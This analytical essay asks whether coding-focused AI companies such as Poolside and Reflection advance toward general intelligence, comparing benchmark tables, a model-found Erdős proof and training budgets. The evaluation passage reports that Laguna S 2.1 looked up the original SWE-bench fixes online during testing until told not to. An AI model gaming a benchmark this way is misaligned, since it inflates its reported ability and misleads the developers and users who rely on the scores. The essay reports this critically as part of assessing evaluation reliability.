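Poolside was founded on the view that the path to intelligence runs through coding, and it still holds that view. *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) restates it and presents the new model as evidence. For years the company served mainly government and public-sector customers. It first offered models to a wider public in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model*. These were Laguna M.1, with 225 billion parameters, and the much smaller XS.2. Laguna S 2.1 followed in July. It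 has 118 billion parameters, of which only 8 billion are active (used to process any one token).

One of the models in Poolside's comparison is DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, a general model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about fourteen times as many:

| Test | Laguna S 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 70.2 | 64.0 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual, repairs in several languages | 78.5 | 76.2 |
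| SWE-Bench Pro, changes to software projects | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| DeepSWE, larger new features | 40.4 | 9.0 |
| SWE Atlas, questions about a codebase | 46.2 | 27.2 |
| Toolathlon Verified, realistic work with many tools | 49.7 | 55.9 |

Laguna scores higher than the general model on all five tests of software work but lower on Toolathlon, which covers other jobs. Laguna is very good at programming for its size. If that skill carried over fully to other jobs, it should have led on Toolathlon as well.

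The scores in the table are less comparable than they look, because Poolside tested Laguna in its own harness with generous time limits and took the other models' scores from developers and public leaderboards. It also let Laguna use the internet in most tests. Late in training, a checker flagged over half of Laguna's attempts on the SWE-bench family of tests, and manual inspection showed that the model had been finding the original fixes online. Telling the model not to do this cut the rate to below 2 percent. Poolside published every attempt from the final evaluations, so outsiders can check them.

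Laguna S 2.1 scored 40.4 percent on DeepSWE, while XS 2.1, a smaller model with 33 billion parameters and the same pretraining data, scored 0.3 percent. Poolside attributes most of the difference to post-training. Pengming Wang, who helps to lead its applied research, said the company had improved behaviours, such as checking more, assuming less and not claiming success too early, but had "not necessarily" added more intelligence.

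This resembles the working habits that Mehta and colleagues found after RL on office tasks. Such habits could be useful in many fields, but they are modest evidence that coding leads to general intelligence. They also seem to depend partly on a familiar harness. Poolside says that Laguna sometimes misuses tools in other companies' harnesses when the tool definitions differ slightly from those in its own. The Qwen Team likewise found that training on attempts from one harness transferred poorly to others. If a coding skill weakens when the harness changes, we can't assume that it will carry over to other professions.

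### A proof from a coding model

Poolside's most striking example is mathematical. The central binomial coefficient $B_k$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $2k$, so $B_2 = 6$ and $B_3 = 20$. In 1975, Paul Erdős and three colleagues asked whether only finitely many products of these numbers equal another such product, when every index differs and is at least 2. This is now Erdős problem 397. Laguna S 2.1 worked on it for 68 minutes in a sandbox without Python. It wrote programs in Perl, an older language, to break the numbers into prime factors, noticed a pattern, and found an equation that holds for every whole number $n \ge 0$:

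$$B_{10n+11}\,B_{12n+14}\,B_{15n+18}\,B_{20n+22} = B_{10n+12}\,B_{12n+13}\,B_{15n+17}\,B_{20n+23}$$

There are therefore infinitely many solutions. Checking the equation takes a few lines. Each number on the left has a neighbour on the right whose index is one higher or lower, and neighbours obey

$$\frac{B_{k+1}}{B_k} = \frac{2(2k+1)}{k+1}$$

Dividing the left side by the right and cancelling what appears twice leaves

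$$\frac{(10n+12)(24n+27)(30n+35)}{(12n+14)(15n+18)(40n+45)}$$

The top and bottom both equal $30(5n+6)(6n+7)(8n+9)$, so the fraction is 1 and the two sides are equal.

GPT-5.2 Pro, a general model, had already solved the problem in January 2026. Poolside is confident that Laguna didn't copy that proof, because Laguna's training data ends in November 2025 and its equation has eight indices, while GPT-5.2 Pro's has six. Laguna's run cost about nine cents, according to a log that The Decoder reproduces.

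The proof is limited evidence of transfer, though. The model found the pattern by writing programs, and both the pattern and the proof are easy to check, so this mathematics is unusually close to coding. Poolside also trained the model on 409,000 environments and describes 251,000 of them as software or terminal work. It doesn't say in the announcement what the other 158,000 contained. If they included mathematics, the model had practised the subject directly.

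### Reflection's turn to general models

Reflection AI changed course sooner. In October 2025, about seven months after its public launch, the company announced $2 billion in new funding and a plan to build general models that anyone can download (*Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, 2025). It said that its approach had worked on autonomous coding, but gave no coding scores to support this. It also said that it was "now bringing these methods to general agentic reasoning", which fits the blueprint in its founding essay better than the essay's prediction of seamless transfer.

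The announcement gives commercial and political reasons for the change in direction, mainly that a few closed labs control the most advanced AI, so it is not an admission that coding had failed as a route to general intelligence.

Beam appeared in preview on 5 October 2026 and for download on 16 October. It works only with text, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens from the web and other sources, according to Mynavi News. The table combines the scores that Help Net Security reports for Beam and its Chinese competitors with figures from Poolside:

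| Model | Parameters, total and active | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion, 8 billion | 70.2 | 40.4 |
| Beam | 501 billion, 23 billion | 80.1 | 44.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | about 750 billion, 40 billion | 81.0 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, 50 billion | 88.3 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not given | 90.6 | 74.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | undisclosed | 88.0 | 70.0 |
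| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | 88.8 | 73.0 |

Beam performs about as well as GLM-5.2 and well below the other general models, even at coding. Reflection, the company behind Beam, says it matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with a third to a quarter of the computing per answer. The company estimated this by multiplying active parameters by the number of tokens written. Beam has 1.7 times fewer active parameters, so it would also have to write about 1.7 to 2.3 times fewer tokens. That would make Beam cheaper to run, but the estimate doesn't include the computing used to train it.

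The early results from outside the company are weaker. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, combines scores from several fields into one index. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, reports that Beam scored 30 on this index and ranked tenth among models with downloadable weights, while the leader scored 46. After Artificial Analysis rescaled the index, FutureSearch gave Beam about 17.7 and the new leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46.5. These combined scores don't show which fields lowered Beam's score the most.

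### Magic and the automated engineer

Poolside's Terminal-Bench ranking can't be used to judge Magic, because none of the 22 models in it comes from Magic. A coding benchmark would also be an incomplete test of Steinberger's plan. He expects an automated engineer to build better AI, so a fuller test would check whether a company's coding model speeds up work on its successors.

A researcher at Poolside had Laguna S 2.1 optimise the harness the company uses for training and evaluation. The model tried one change at a time, measured the effect, and kept only changes that helped. After 20 attempts, the harness ran 5.2 percent faster and allocated about 70 percent less memory. It reached its best speed on the ninth attempt. This is useful engineering, but by Amdahl's law it would speed up research as a whole by much less than 5 percent.

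### Unequal budgets

Laguna S 2.1's developer says the model can do at a small size what only the leading models could do in coding six months earlier. So more than three years after its founding, the company that bet on coding was still behind general models at coding. This is evidence against the idea that specialising would let a small company quickly overtake the large labs. It is much weaker evidence about whether code is the best use of a given amount of computing power, because the companies' budgets were so different.

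Poolside began training Laguna S 2.1 on 4,096 Nvidia H200 chips and released it 60 days later, which would be about 246,000 chip-days if every chip ran the whole time. Reflection used about 10,500 newer and faster chips for four weeks of RL, or 294,000 chip-days, not counting any pretraining. The largest labs don't publish enough to make the same calculation, but they have far more chips than either company. Even a large budget doesn't guarantee a leading model, though. The day before Reflection released Beam, Meta released an open model with 816 billion parameters, and it too trailed the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

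The strategies also overlap considerably. Anthropic and OpenAI stress coding but train on all kinds of data, while the specialists pretrain on general text, and Reflection also trains its models directly on professional work. If Claude does well at law, the reason could be its coding training or its exposure to law, and the published scores fit both explanations.

Thinking Machines Lab is closer to Reflection in size. Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, founded it in February 2025 to build general models, about a year after Reflection started on coding agents. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that Thinking Machines' second-generation model, released in November 2026, scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index. Reflection's Beam scored about 17.7 on the same rescaled version of the index. The younger company, which builds general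 models, was therefore ahead on a broad measure with a model of roughly Beam's size. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion in a single round in 2025, and neither company was short of money, but Reflection's main computing cluster only became available in June 2026.

This comparison covers only one pair of companies, and Inkling 2 Small had a predecessor to build on, while Beam was a first attempt. Thinking Machines also trained Inkling 2 Small with RL on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The company says the resulting model is better at coding and at checking its own work, but not fully ready for conversation, with wordy answers, poor formatting and too many forward slashes. These faults show that coding practice doesn't automatically teach a model to write well. But because Thinking Machines also relied heavily on code, Inkling's lead over Beam doesn't show that a general lab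 does better by neglecting code.
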